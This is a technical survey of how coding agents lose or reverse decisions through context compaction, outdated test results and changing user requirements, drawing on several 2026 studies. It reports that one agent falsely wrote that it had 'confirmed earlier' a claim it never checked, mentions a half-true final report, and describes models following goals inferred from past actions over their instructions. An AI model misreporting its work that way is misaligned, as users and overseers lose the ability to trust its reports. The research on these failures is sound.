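Suppose an agent has made 100 independent decisions with two options each, and may later need to recall any one of them without error from a summary. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of decisions. If two different sets led to the same summary, the agent would recall a decision incorrectly for one of them. It therefore needs 2¹⁰⁰ different summaries, which takes at least 100 bits, and 100 bits are enough because each decision can be stored in one bit.

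A hundred bits is about thirteen characters of text, so lack of space cannot explain why a summary of several thousand words leaves out whether to skip or overwrite a customer. But the calculation assumes Alice and Bob have agreed on the list of 100 questions in advance. A summarizing model has no such list, so it has to recognize the decisions among file contents, test logs and passing thoughts, some of which look like decisions but were later dropped.

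Tirmazi and colleagues also compare summaries with methods that only select existing items. They construct a case with n possible items in which a rewritten message needs n bits and a selection needs n log₂ n. For n = 1,024, the rewritten message needs 1,024 bits and the selection needs 10,240. Rewriting can save space, but it can also introduce events that never happened into a summary. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a case in which Claude Code's summaries recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results, which later sessions inherited without checking.

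Tirmazi and colleagues tested the compaction service in Anthropic's API, using Claude Opus 4.8, to see how far a deployed system falls short of the theoretical optimum. They had the service compact a context containing 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens. They told it that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address was on the list. They then asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses that were not on the list, and repeated the test with three random samples.

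The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, the same model erred on 2% of the questions, so the loss came from compaction. The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, just under one bit per address. The theoretical minimum error at that length is about 26%, and a Bloom filter, a simple data structure for testing set membership, errs about a third of the time. The summaries instead described the list's general features, such as its many imitation banking pages.

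This is a harsh test for a summarizer and a poor guide to how often one drops a decision, because thousands of unrelated strings have no gist to preserve, while a decision about the importer fits in a sentence. The test is more useful for showing that a summarizing model replaces particular items with a description of them when it cannot keep everything. It can lose a decision the same way, by turning "skip repeated rows" into "fix duplicate handling".

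### What happens when compactions accumulate

Most harnesses do not return to the full history for each new summary. Let L(k) be the text that has accumulated since the last compaction, C(k) the compacted text that results from compaction k, and f the summarizing step. Then

C(k) = f(C(k−1) + L(k)),

so the second summary is partly a summary of the first. The reason is cost. By Tirmazi and colleagues' estimate, deriving a 100,000-token summary afresh from 800,000 tokens of history costs $13 with Claude Fable 5, and writing it takes about 26 minutes. The consequence is that a decision missing from one summary cannot reappear in the next, unless the agent has made it again or looked it up in the meantime.

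Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured how many project constraints survive this scheme. They wrote a simulated 88-turn conversation that mentioned 20 constraints once each, in passing, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. Claude summarized the conversation and, after more work, summarized the result again. On average over five repetitions, 91% of the constraints survived one compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. With the full conversation in context, the model had all 20.

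No constraint was wholly lost at the first compaction, since the remaining 9% survived in part. But the figures do not isolate the effect of repetition, because the text also became shorter each time, to a ninth of its original length, then a seventeenth, then a thirty-first. A single compaction straight to a thirty-first might have lost as much, and Zahn and Chana do not report one for the constraints. Their results vary a lot with the set-up. In one test on pharmacological facts, Claude could still answer 40% of questions after 37-fold compression, while in another Claude Sonnet 4.5 could answer none after 5-fold compression. Zahn and Chana are also proposing an alternative to summaries, an external store of individual facts that they call Knowledge Objects, which preserved every constraint in their tests. The drop from 91% to 46% shows that such losses can be large, but another conversation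 could easily give quite different percentages.

Zahn and Chana deliberately chose constraints that differed from common practice, and after losing one, the model went back to common practice without signalling any doubt. This suggests that on an ambiguous task, compaction pushes an agent toward the usual interpretation. If the importer agent had chosen the less usual one, compaction would tend to switch it without explanation, and further compactions would tend to leave it there. The agent would oscillate only if something, such as its own earlier code, brought the first interpretation back.

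Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, break the chain of summaries with a simple rule: never compact a compaction. Their method discards C(k−1) and works only on the text that has arrived since, so that

C(k) = f(L(k)).

The step f keeps the task description, the most recent turns, short tool outputs, a brief signature of each tool call and the first 300 characters of each piece of reasoning. It uses no model and rewrites nothing. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a mostly correct summary is dangerous because the agent assumes it is complete and does not go back to the files. Excerpts with obvious gaps give the agent a reason to reread the files.

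The drawback is that a decision the agent makes before the first compaction survives it as an excerpt, then disappears at the second unless the agent has repeated it since. The task description always stays, so on an ambiguous ticket the agent would still see the ambiguity after losing its decision about how to resolve it. Nguyen and colleagues reply that the lost text still has an effect, because the agent had the first excerpts in view during the second stretch of work and its later words and edits carry traces of them. They infer this from good results in long runs and did not trace any particular decision.

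With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 using this method and 55.5% using the harness's own summaries. On the hardest of the KernelBench tasks tested, which involve making code for graphics processors run faster, Kimi K2.7 reached a speed-up of 3.58 times after 400 steps with this method, compared with 3.47 with summaries and 2.86 with truncation. But this code has a clear measure of success, so an agent that forgets why it preferred one version can time both again. The importer agent has no similar way to find out which phone number the user wanted.

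### Replaying one lost decision

Most of these studies score tasks or recalled facts. Woolford and Suzuki instead followed one decision through compaction, in the session where an agent planned to intercept Pi's copy function and then built a workaround. They saved the session's state just before its first compaction, including the conversation, the project files and the agent's home directory, and restarted it many times from that point. The conversation was already over the threshold, so each run began with compaction, and the runs differed mainly in the compaction method. A run ended when the agent reported back to the user, or after 90 minutes, so the user had no chance to object and correct the agent, as the user did in the original session.

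They compared three methods, running each one 35 times:

- **Pi's default** has the model write a summary under fixed headings. The summarizing call does not see the agent's reasoning, and the agent has no tool for looking up the old conversation.
- **pi-vcc**, a popular extension, uses fixed rules. It keeps a recent stretch of the conversation and reduces everything earlier to a short digest. A search tool can return earlier entries, but no reasoning.
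- **TC**, short for transparent-compact-pi, is Woolford's own extension. It keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text in the original order, with a one-line signature for each tool call, and drops outputs and reasoning. It also tells the agent what is missing, and its lookup tool can search the full session, including the reasoning.

None of the three left the decision itself in the new context, because the agent had stated it only in its reasoning. A run counted as keeping its direction if the agent's committed code hooked into Pi's own copying, so that an ordinary mouse selection produced clean text. Three instances of Claude Opus scored each run without knowing which method it had used, and they agreed every time. Woolford and Suzuki registered their hypotheses before running each experiment. The p-values below are one-sided. Except for the comparison between no compaction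 and TC, they come from Boschloo's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples.

| Experiment | Kept direction | Compared with | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TC: 24 of 35 | pi-vcc: 12 of 35 | 0.0028 |
| 1 | TC: 24 of 35 | Pi's default: 13 of 35 | 0.0052 |
| 2 | No compaction: 15 of 15 | TC: 24 of 35 | 0.0010 (test that it is not worse by 15 points or more) |
| 2 | No compaction: 15 of 15 | pi-vcc: 12 of 35 | 0.0000022 |
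| 2 | No compaction: 15 of 15 | Pi's default: 13 of 35 | 0.0000068 |
| 3 | TC without its guidance to the agent: 20 of 35 | TC: 24 of 35 | 0.18 |
| 4 | TC without access to old reasoning: 40 of 70 | pi-vcc and Pi's default together: 25 of 70 | 0.0061 |
| 5 (GPT-6.1 Terra) | TC without access to old reasoning: 14 of 20 | Pi's default: 0 of 20 | 0.00000042 |

The second experiment provides a baseline for the others. Without it, the 22 failures under Pi's default could simply reflect a model that tends to abandon its plans. With its history intact, the same model carried out its plan in all 15 runs. These runs needed a larger context window and therefore a slightly different model configuration, but the configuration does not seem to explain the result, since TC kept its direction in 7 of 10 runs on it.

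The third and fourth experiments each remove one part of TC. Removing the guidance, the text that describes what is missing and how the agent can recover it, lowered the count from 24 to 20. That difference could be chance, and with 35 runs in each group the test could have detected only a large effect. Without access to the old reasoning, TC still clearly outperformed the other two methods, so the agent could often resume its plan without seeing the sentence where it had adopted that plan.

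In the fifth experiment, GPT-6.1 Terra, a hosted model from OpenAI, took over the session from the same point. All 20 of its summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation, and 16 included the conclusion that Pi had no supported way to intercept the copy. None of the 20 runs kept the direction. Woolford and Suzuki left pi-vcc out of this comparison because its digest in a pilot cut off the user's request without marking the cut, and half the runs stopped to ask the user to finish the message.

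### The statement of a decision and its traces

Woolford and Suzuki explain these results by distinguishing two records of a decision. The first is its explicit statement, here a line of reasoning in which the agent resolved to get the object that runs Pi's terminal interface and wrap its copy function. The second is everything the agent wrote and did as a result. For example, right after first considering the idea, the agent wrote in its visible text that it would check how extensions connect to that object, and it searched the code for this. The visible text doesn't state a decision, but it makes sense only if such a connection might exist.

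Recovering the explicit statement worked when the agent did it in time. In six of the 35 runs with TC, the agent looked up the earlier design and recovered the plan. In five of these, it adopted the plan at once and carried it out. In the sixth, it asked only after rereading Pi's code without the plan in mind, and eventually reported that the built-in copying could not be replaced. Guidance seems to have prompted these questions. Of the 37 lookups made with guidance, 8 concerned the design or earlier decisions, compared with none of the 37 made without it, although the tool could have answered such questions.

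The traces had a weaker but wider influence. In 28 of the 70 runs where the agent could not recover reasoning, it quoted or paraphrased the sentence about how extensions connect to the interface. It kept the direction in 21 of those 28 runs (75%), compared with 19 of the other 42 (45%). TC preserves that sentence verbatim. In pi-vcc's digest, the agent could see that it had read the relevant file, but not what it had concluded.

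Under every method, most successful runs had to work the plan out again from Pi's code, and the surviving traces helped them do so. Across the five groups of compacted Qwen runs, 76 runs had already stated the idea of intercepting the copy when they reread the file that contains the copying code, and 65 of them (86%) kept to it. Another 86 runs reread the file without having stated the idea, and 38 of them (44%) went in that direction. All of these runs read the same lines, but one agent concluded that Pi fixes the copy function at start-up, where an extension cannot change it, and another that an extension could overwrite it. This pattern is consistent with repeated sampling from a divided model, with the surviving traces shifting the odds towards one answer.

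These comparisons come from reading the runs after scoring them, and the agents chose what to reread and quote. An agent whose run was going well for other reasons may have been more likely to mention the plan early. The experiments with TC's parts removed are firmer evidence, but they don't isolate the effect of the traces either, because TC differs in several ways from the methods it is compared with.

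A summary can also replace the traces with something false. In 26 of 35 cases, the summary under Pi's default stated without qualification that an extension could not intercept the copy, although the agent had concluded that it could. Some agents then treated the claim as their own finding, including one that wrote "I confirmed earlier there's no public API to intercept copySelection" when it had never done so. Yet the Qwen runs with such a summary did not clearly do worse than the others, and in several of them the agent rejected the claim within a few dozen steps. For Qwen, the missing reasons may therefore have mattered more than the false claim.

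The missing reasons also explain the most common failure. An agent reading Pi's code will naturally suspect that an extension cannot reach the copy function. The agent had raised and resolved this doubt before compaction. Afterwards, it could still find grounds for the doubt in the code, but the resolution was gone. Of the 56 runs in the first experiment that lost the direction, 35 ended with the agent concluding that the interception was impossible. The same problem applies to the importer. The agent can see the danger of overwriting stored data every time it reads the code, but the argument that settled the matter may exist only in the deleted text.

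### How far one session can take the argument

The experiment gives strong evidence about cause, but its 22 failures in 35 runs don't show how often summaries derail agents in general, because Woolford and Suzuki chose this session after compaction had visibly derailed it. They report finding only this one clear case and a handful of less clear ones. The original session also ran under pi-vcc, one of the methods they later compared, so they selected it partly because that method had failed.

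The researchers who ran the comparison also developed TC, and it was already ahead in pilot runs on the same session, at about 70% or more against 40% for the others. Registering the hypotheses and hiding the method from the scorers protects against biased scoring, but not against a test case that happens to suit TC. In this session, the useful traces were in the agent's early visible text, which TC keeps and pi-vcc discards. If they had been in the tool outputs, which TC drops, its advantage might have been smaller. The scoring of unfinished runs also slightly favoured TC, but the results held under two alternative scorings.

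Qwen3.8-27B is also a small model, and larger ones may do better. In an earlier study by Woolford, TC's advantage over Pi's default in retaining facts and commitments shrank with GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model. But all 20 Terra runs failed under summaries, which is evidence that size alone doesn't solve the problem. A larger window would have avoided the problem here, since the uncompacted runs reached a median of 297,000 tokens and Claude Fable 5 has a million-token window. Those runs also read about twice as many tokens as the compacted ones, and a longer job would fill the larger window too.

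The experiment's main limitation for studying oscillation is that it measures only where an agent ends up. An agent that dropped the interception and finished with a workaround changed direction once. An agent that dropped the interception, began a workaround and returned to the interception before committing its code would count as having kept its direction throughout. One successful run came close to switching and returning. The agent began by wrongly recalling that an extension could not intercept the copy, then looked up its earlier plan and carried it out within 22 minutes. It did not switch, because it built nothing on the false memory. At least half of the runs under each method went through two or more compactions, so agents had time to switch and return, but the scores do not show whether any did.

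## Superseded requirements and outdated results in the agent's context

Outdated text left in the context can make an agent revisit a decision, as can compaction that removes text the agent needed. A long conversation contains instructions the user has since replaced, plans the agent has dropped, and test results from code that has since changed, usually with nothing to mark them as outdated.

Suppose the importer agent has chosen interpretation A, and its first version decides whom to skip by comparing only surnames. It runs a test that imports Ana Ruiz and then Luis Ruiz, a new customer. The test fails with the message "expected 2 customers, found 1", because the importer treated Luis as a duplicate of Ana and skipped him. The agent changes the comparison to full names, which fixes the bug, but doesn't rerun the test. Twenty steps later, while it works on the JSON function, that message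 is still the latest test result in its context. The agent concludes from it that skipping loses customers, and switches to overwriting.

The failure does not justify switching from skipping existing records to overwriting them. It came from a version of the code that no longer exists, and it revealed a bug in the comparison, not whether the user wants old phone numbers kept. If the agent later notices that overwriting destroys stored data and restores the skip, it has oscillated between the two interpretations. An old instruction can cause the same problem. If the user first asked for existing records to be updated and later asked for them to be left alone, both messages are in the context, and the agent may act on the earlier one.

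### Test results from an earlier version of the code

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, tested the effect of outdated results on 30 short Python functions with bugs. They first had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, revise each program three times, whether or not it was already correct. In one version, the model saw an up-to-date execution trace before each revision, listing the outcome of the tests and up to three failures. The share of correct programs was 82.0% after one revision, 67.3% after two and 69.3% after three. By the end, in 16% of the runs, the model had produced a correct program and then broken it.

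These traces were current, so the decline is evidence about forced revision, not outdated information. Revision did not always lower correctness. When the model learned only whether the tests had passed, 70.0% of programs were correct after the first revision and 72.0% after the third. Some of the decline may also be a scoring artefact. In a later experiment with the same model and current traces, the model appeared to break five programs, but in all five cases it had replied that the work was done and included no code, which the harness counted as a broken program.

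That later experiment isolates the effect of outdated traces. For 27 of the tasks, Gao and colleagues froze one wrong and one correct program, so that every condition started from identical code. The model then had one chance to revise the code and could return it unchanged. The table shows how many correct programs each model broke, out of 135 attempts.

| What the model saw with a correct program | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
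|---|---|---|
| Current trace | 5 | 4 |
| Trace from the earlier, wrong program | 12 | 34 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| A note that no feedback was available | 0 | 10 |

The 14B model broke 22.2 percentage points more programs after reading outdated traces than after reading current ones (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 37.0), a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But it also broke 17 programs after reading neutral text unrelated to the task. It edited the code in 78% of cases after neutral text and 82% after an outdated trace, compared with 47% after a current one. A current trace that shows every test passing probably makes the model more likely to stop editing. The 12.6-point difference in broken programs between outdated traces and neutral text was not significant after the correction. The experiment is therefore better evidence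 that agents need a current result than that an old failure report is harmful in itself.

In one task, the 7B model plainly followed the old report. The correct function shifts each letter by four places, and the earlier wrong version shifted it by twelve. When given the wrong version's failure report, the model changed four back to twelve in all five attempts. The report's inputs and expected outputs were accurate, but it described code that had since been replaced. The 14B model did not make this mistake, though it broke programs in other tasks. The 7B model restored an old bug, but the researchers had supplied the earlier version, so the model was not returning to an interpretation of its own.

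Gao and colleagues also give a formula for when another revision is worthwhile. Let q(t) be the share of programs that are correct after revision t, α the share of wrong programs that a revision repairs, and β the share of correct programs that it breaks. Then

q(t+1) − q(t) = (1 − q(t))α − q(t)β.

With current traces, the 14B model repaired 120 of 135 wrong programs (α ≈ 0.89) and broke 4 of 135 correct ones (β ≈ 0.03). If 90% of programs start out correct, another revision raises that share to about 96%. With outdated traces, β is about 0.25 and the revision lowers the share to about 76%, a loss that grows with the initial share of correct programs. This assumes that outdated traces leave α unchanged, which the experiment did not test.

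They propose storing every test result with a fingerprint of the code that produced it. When the fingerprint doesn't match the current code, the harness reruns the test or blocks the agent from making revisions based on that result. In the importer example, correcting the name comparison would change the fingerprint, so the message about the missing customer would no longer count as current. This rule would necessarily have blocked all 46 of the harmful revisions that followed outdated traces, since it prevents any revision based on an outdated result.

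Gao and colleagues also ran a stricter policy live with the 7B model. It combined fingerprints with extra tests that every patch had to pass, and it kept the last version known to be good. With this policy, the model broke none of the correct programs, compared with 13 of 135 without it, but repaired 93 wrong programs instead of 100. All 13 breakages came from three tasks, too few to rule out chance. On 24 bugs from real repositories, the researchers found no significant effect, largely because the agents rarely finished. None of the four models completed more than 12 of its 288 runs in the main comparison. The evidence that outdated test results cause harm therefore comes from small models working on single functions. Stronger agents may rerun their tests, but it is unknown how often they fail to.

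Masking old tool outputs might help as a side effect, because it would remove the message about the missing customer once that message was old enough. A summary might instead preserve the message as a known problem with skipping.

### How often users change the requirements

Test results go out of date whenever the agent edits the code, but a requirement goes out of date only when the user changes it. Users do add requirements as they go. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turns real coding sessions into test tasks, and 87.6% of those tasks drew on at least one user message after the first.

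In *Requirements After the First Edit* (September 2026; summarized in *The 2× Rework Tax*, 2026), Jiang, Cheng and colleagues measured the rework that follows such messages. They replayed the edits recorded in 3,553 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a collection of real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, to see what the agent had written by the time each new requirement arrived. In the five edits after a new requirement, the agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of their own code, compared with 29.4 lines after similar points in the same sessions where no requirement arrived. The ratio is 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.31 to 2.82.

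The difference of about 28 lines estimates the rework caused by users stating requirements late. Agents discard the other 29 lines anyway, through debugging, tidying and any reinterpretation of the task. Jiang and colleagues did not separate these causes, so the 29 lines are only a loose upper limit on the code lost to oscillation in these sessions. They found that 74% of the lines lost after a new requirement had survived at least three earlier edits. When a log shows settled code being deleted, it therefore makes sense to check for a message from the user before suspecting the agent.

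The measurements are rough. The researchers checked the lines their method had flagged as invalidated and found that only 40% of the flags were correct. A stricter way of choosing the comparison points lowered the ratio to 1.66, with an interval that just includes 1. A controlled experiment supports the direction of the effect. Agents changed 9.3 lines in the second round of a task when the researchers withheld a constraint until then, compared with 0.1 when they knew it from the start. Final test correctness was 92.9% with the delay and 95.0% without it.

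Only 10.7% of late requirements contradicted what the user had already said, and only 18% to 22% of the sessions that started from a clean state contained a late requirement. When a late requirement does contradict an earlier one, the context contains two incompatible instructions from the same person. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, attributes 4.3% of the problems it identified to "context loss", including a case where an agent went back to an earlier style of user interface. Oscillation would look much the same to a user, but the category also includes plain forgetting.

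### The same requirements after different conversations

*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether superseded requirements mislead agents by comparing conversations that end with the same requirements. It uses five tasks from real Python projects. One task concerns a function that retrieves secrets such as passwords. The function must raise an error if a required secret is missing and return a default if an optional one is missing. In the direct version, the user states both rules once. In the override version, the user first asks for the old behaviour and then explicitly replaces it with the same two rules. Three other versions state the rules twice, split them over several messages, or add a temporary request that the user later cancels.

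Every run started from a fresh copy of the project, and the agent saw the whole conversation before it wrote any code. Wu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-Mini, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi-K2.7-Code, each in two harnesses. On average the history made almost no difference, with agents meeting the final requirements in 78.8% of runs with the direct version and 78.7% with the other four.

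In 100 cases, the agent succeeded with the direct version and also had valid results for all four alternatives. In 35 of these, it failed on at least one alternative. For example, in a run of the secrets task with the override version, the agent kept the behaviour that the user had explicitly replaced.

Chance alone could produce the observed figure of 35%. Each case gives the agent four more opportunities to fail, and coding agents often get different results from identical input. If every run succeeded independently with a probability of 79%, about 62% of the direct successes would fail at least once in four further attempts. The observed figure is lower, presumably because some tasks are easy enough that the agent succeeds every time. Attributing the failures to the history would require knowing how many direct successes fail when the agent receives the direct version four more times.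 Wu and colleagues acknowledge the randomness, but their analysis has no such baseline.

The failure counts by type don't suggest that superseded requirements are the problem either. Stating the same rules twice led to 19 failures, a cancelled request to 13, a split to 11 and an explicit replacement to only 8. If agents had particular trouble ignoring old instructions, replacement and cancellation should have caused the most failures. The study had only five tasks, so the ranking is uncertain, but it gives little reason to think that one clearly stated correction confuses a current agent.

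*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations with many changes. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, is built from tasks in programming, mathematics, database queries, tool use and summarization. A model plays a user who adds requirements, replaces values and withdraws constraints over many messages, then asks for the answer without repeating what still applies. Zhang and colleagues kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade.

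All eight tested models did much worse in these conversations. They gave fully correct answers to 58% to 64% of the 125 test tasks when a single message contained the final task, and to 18% to 26% in the hardest conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 18%, and GPT-5.4 from 61% to 22%.

The length of the conversation explains little of this. Zhang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-122B conversations with as many turns as those with changes, but in which the user stated everything at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. Its mean score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 it achieved with a single message, compared with 0.469 in conversations with changes. It solved all 20 programming tasks in the long conversations without changes, but only ten in those with changes.

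This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of superseded requirements, because the conversations with changes also reveal the task piece by piece. A model could ignore every obsolete requirement and still fail to put the pieces together. Some of the transcripts suggest this, since agents often correctly dropped a requirement after the user withdrew it, and a common mistake in the tool-use tasks was putting a new value in the wrong place. IntentFlux shows that current models lose track of requirements that change over a long conversation, but it is still unclear how many of the failures come from acting on an old requirement.

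### The pull of the agent's own earlier work

An agent's context also contains its own past actions, which can influence it more than its instructions do. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, told the agent to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to invest in environmentally friendly companies. The newer models in the study, all from 2025, hardly deviated from the profit goal over 30 steps.

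The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had given in to the pressure. The context still contained the instruction to maximize profit, but it also contained 30 steps of decisions that departed from that instruction. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to depart from it. Across the trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the stated goal.

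In another experiment, each model continued from its own history. It pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions, without announcing the change or leaving a copy of the old instruction. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting. The stakeholder messages now contained arguments for profit, so the history was not the only influence. But the experiment suggests that a model can infer a goal from its own past behaviour and follow it instead of the one in its instructions.

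A third set-up had the agent minimize emissions for a time and then return to maximizing profit. Many models that took over such a run recognized the new goal and put new money into profitable companies, but kept the fund's existing environmental shares, even though they were instructed to use the whole budget. A customer importer has the same fault if its new code skips existing customers while its old code overwrites them.

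These experiments were small, with ten runs each, and most models recovered from inherited behaviour in a simulated emergency room. The inherited behaviour also pulled the models in one direction. An agent that imitates its past tends to continue with its first interpretation, which leads to lock-in if that interpretation was wrong. Oscillation becomes more likely once the agent has switched, because its context then contains precedents for both interpretations. After step 5 of the importer log, the agent can find its own arguments for skipping and for overwriting, and nothing in the conversation marks either set as withdrawn.

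### Keeping the current requirements outside the conversation

An obvious remedy is to state what currently applies in one place. Zhang and colleagues came across the simplest form of this by accident. In a set of interactive tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.697 when the requirements never changed and 0.594 when they did. This loss was absent in an earlier version of the test, where the simulated user repeated the final requirements at the end of the conversation and the model scored 0.720.

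Users will not reliably do this themselves, so several groups have proposed that software keep a record. Wu and colleagues suggest a ledger that the agent consults before editing, in which each requirement has a fixed identity, a scope and a status such as active, superseded or cancelled. They have not tested it. For the importer, after the user has changed their mind once, it might look like this:

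| Entry | Requirement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Update an existing customer from the incoming row | User, first message | Superseded by 2 |
| 2 | Keep the stored record and skip the incoming row | User, third message | Active |
| 3 | Two rows are the same customer if the full names match | Agent, after a failed test | Active |
| 4 | Entries 2 and 3 apply to both CSV and JSON files | Agent | Active |

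The source of each entry matters because an agent may revise its own decisions for a good reason but should not overrule the user. Entry 4 would have prevented the mixed code in the invented log if the agent had followed it.

Researchers have built and tested two systems of this kind. StateForge, by Zhang and colleagues, tracks what the user currently wants. *When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) presents ProjectGuard, a system for long coding projects that also tracks the decisions made along the way and the structure of the code.

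| | StateForge | ProjectGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Active requirements, and conclusions drawn from them | Designs, decisions and the evidence for them; a list of files, classes and function signatures |
| How it is built | A tracking model reads the conversation | A model reads the conversation, and another component reads the code's change history |
| When it changes | After each user message | After each coding turn |
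| How the agent reads it | The harness inserts it just before the latest user message | The harness adds a short brief to each new request |

StateForge deletes a requirement when the user withdraws or replaces it, along with any conclusion that depended on it. In the importer example, "the old phone number can be discarded" follows from the instruction to overwrite, so it should disappear when the user replaces that instruction. An ordinary summary might keep the conclusion, since nothing in the sentence itself is obsolete. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, two harnesses that shorten the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, about the same as the model's 0.367 without help, while StateForge raised the score to 0.467.

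That gain of 0.100 has a confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.171, and it may not come from the tracking. When Zhang and colleagues compared parts of the system in a second set of runs, StateForge scored 0.428. A plain recap of the conversation, with the same number of model calls and the same amount of text, scored 0.441, a difference well within chance. Giving the model some restatement before it answers may matter more than careful tracking. Also, only 20 of the 125 tasks were programming problems.

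ProjectGuard is closer to the work of a coding agent. In March 2026 or earlier, Yan and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex implement the methods of 20 recent machine-learning papers. In one condition, the agent received the whole paper at the start. In the other, it received around 60 requests that gradually revealed the method, with alternatives and revisions. A model then graded 371 components of the finished programs from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful), and its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample.

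With Claude Code, the average grade was 3.031 when the agent had the full paper and 2.718 when the method emerged gradually. ProjectGuard raised the latter to 3.000. It therefore recovered

(3.000 − 2.718) / (3.031 − 2.718) ≈ 90%

of the gap. The number of fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181, and the number that were missing or wrong fell from 72 to 49.

One of the failures without ProjectGuard resembles an unexplained switch. By the fortieth request, the conversation had settled how a neural network layer would update three quantities, and the agent had built part of this as a separate module. When it later assembled the full model, it bypassed the module, left out one of the three updates and changed another, though the user had not asked for this. The agent did not return to the settled design. Yan and colleagues compared only finished programs, so their scores cannot measure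 how many designs an agent left and later restored.

The 90% is for the average over all papers, and results varied a lot between papers. Calculated paper by paper, the mean recovery was 51%. The grade improved on 13 papers, stayed the same on 4 and got worse on 3. Each condition had one run per paper, so part of this variation is due to chance. Codex had almost nothing to recover, since its average grade was 3.245 with the full paper and 3.242 without. On 15 of the 19 papers where the change could be calculated, ProjectGuard did help Codex reuse code it had already written. The researchers did not compare ProjectGuard with a plain recap, so the doubt about StateForge applies here too.

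### How a record can fail

An error in the record carries the same authority as a correct entry. Suppose the tracking model misreads "leave existing records alone" as applying only to CSV files. That mistake then appears at the top of every later request and may mislead an agent that would have read the original message correctly. The quality of the tracking model therefore matters. StateForge scored 0.428 with a tracker of 122 billion parameters, 0.399 with one of 9 billion, and only 0.156 with one of 2 billion, far below the 0.367 that the model had reached in earlier runs with no tracker. Training on the task later raised the score with a 2-billion-parameter tracker to 0.445, so the tracker's size is not decisive.

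Errors can also come from the agent. ProjectGuard is designed to record only what the user has asked for or the project has accepted, and to favor correcting an existing entry over adding a new one. But if it accepted the half-true final report in the invented log, its record would be wrong about the JSON function. Its list of files and function signatures would not expose the error, because a function that skips and a function that overwrites can have the same signature. The agent's own tests may not expose it either, since Yan and colleagues found that the pass rate on such tests was a poor guide to how faithful the program was.

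An agent may not follow even a perfect record. When Zhang and colleagues replaced StateForge's estimate with the exact final requirements, the score rose to 0.549, still well short of the 0.778 for a single message. The old conversation was still in the context and evidently still influenced the agent. Starting a fresh session with only the record would remove that influence, and ProjectGuard does so when it expects to run out of context. However, the agent can then no longer see anything the record omits.

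Both systems show the agent the record, so they don't rely on the agent to look it up. This is probably wise, since the agents in Woolford and Suzuki's experiment never looked up an earlier decision unless the harness had told them what was missing.

A harness can go further and block work that conflicts with the record. *REVISE* (2026) describes a system that rejects an agent's work at commit time if it relies on a version of the request that the user has since changed. The SWE-chat collection contains 174 cases, across 118 sessions, in which a user sent a revision while the agent was already working. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a check that compares the code with a set of linked specification files at every commit and stops the work if they don't match. The check uses no model, so it always gives the same result for the same files. It can detect an undeclared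 dependency or a missing test, but it could tell skipping from overwriting only if someone had written a test that checks Ana Ruiz's phone number.

For oscillation, the timing of updates is a more basic limitation. StateForge updates its record after each user message, and ProjectGuard after each coding turn. The agent in the invented log switches to B and back to A within a single turn, without a new user message, so neither system would have recorded anything between the two switches. To help in this case, the agent or the harness would have to record an interpretation when the agent first acts on it, at step 2 of the log, and present it again at step 4, when the agent opens the JSON function.

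## How often coding agents undo their own edits

A record that the harness updates between turns will miss an agent switching interpretations within a turn, but the agent's edits often reveal the switch. In the importer log, the agent replaces the CSV code from step 2 in step 5, then restores it in step 6. Researchers have counted reversed edits in thousands of trajectories, and no other measured behaviour is closer to oscillation. However, their rules for counting reversals differ greatly, and none checks how the agent interpreted the task.

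### Reconstructing what the agent changed

A trajectory normally lists the edits an agent requested, but not the state of the code after each one. To find reversals, a researcher has to reapply the edits in order to the original files. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) does this and tracks which step last wrote each line. It discards any trajectory whose rebuilt files differ from the patch the agent submitted, and 96.7% of trajectories on SWE-bench Verified pass.

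A method that takes less work is to note when each part of the final patch first appeared in the trajectory. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that progress measured this way can never go down, so the method misses cases where an agent writes a fix and then removes it. That study rebuilds the files after every edit, accounting for the editor's undo command and for Git commands that restore one file or all of them. Agents can also undo an edit by retyping the old code, as the importer agent does at step 6. Comparing the rebuilt files would reveal this, but searching for undo commands would not.

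### Overwritten edits in 2,500 bug fixes

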